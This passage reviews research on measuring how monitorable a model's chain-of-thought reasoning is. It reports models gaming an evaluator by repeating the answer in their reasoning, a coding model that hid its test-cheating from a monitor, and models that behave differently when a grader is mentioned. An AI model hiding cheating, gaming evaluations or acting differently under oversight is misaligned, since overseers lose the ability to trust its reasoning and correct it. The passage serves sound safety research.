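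Anwar and colleagues also tested whether copying the answer into the reasoning is an easy way to raise the score. When they told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator would reward reasoning that made its answer predictable, the share of responses whose reasoning contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in mutual information, although their estimate of it rose by about a quarter. A judge's rating of how fully the reasoning explained the answer fell from 3.81 to 3.52 out of 4.

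*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses mutual information in a separate stage of training. The reward doesn't increase for further gains in reasoning that is already informative, so training concentrates on the rest. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so that it can't easily invent a private code. The table shows the effect on a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating.

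| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that it flags by mistake | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement in detection. Rewarding length alone made the reasoning about as long as the full training did, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating programs. After the full training, the monitor still missed more than 60% of them.

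A toy model in the follow-up shows why more bits need not mean more openness. The reasoning either describes cheating or looks honest, and the program either cheats or doesn't. If all four combinations are equally likely, the reasoning carries no information about the program, and a monitor that takes the reasoning at face value is right half the time. If the reasoning always matches the program, it carries 1 bit. It also carries 1 bit if the reasoning looks honest before every cheating program and describes cheating before every honest one, but then the monitor is always wrong. A model that always cheats and always admits it scores 0 bits because its output never varies.

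The information can also rise because the behaviour changes. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, in which the model keeps cheating but describes it, from *replacement*, in which it writes different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. To tell which had occurred in the coding model, they gave the new model's reasoning to the old one. The old model then wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, up from 12.0% with its own reasoning and close to the new model's 48.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacement. This is good for safety, but it means that the extra bits did not mainly come from the model describing cheating that it had previously left out of its reasoning.

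This measure is also poorly suited to detecting reliance on oversight cues, because it takes the prompt as known and the cue is part of the prompt. Suppose a model always follows a rule when the prompt mentions a grader and always breaks it otherwise. Given the prompt, its choice is certain, so its reasoning carries zero bits about whether it will follow the rule, even if the grader is explicitly given there as the reason. The randomised comparison gives 1 bit for the same model. Anwar and colleagues doubt that their analysis covers properties of the model, such as its awareness of its situation, because they assume that the monitor is meant to detect a property of the output.
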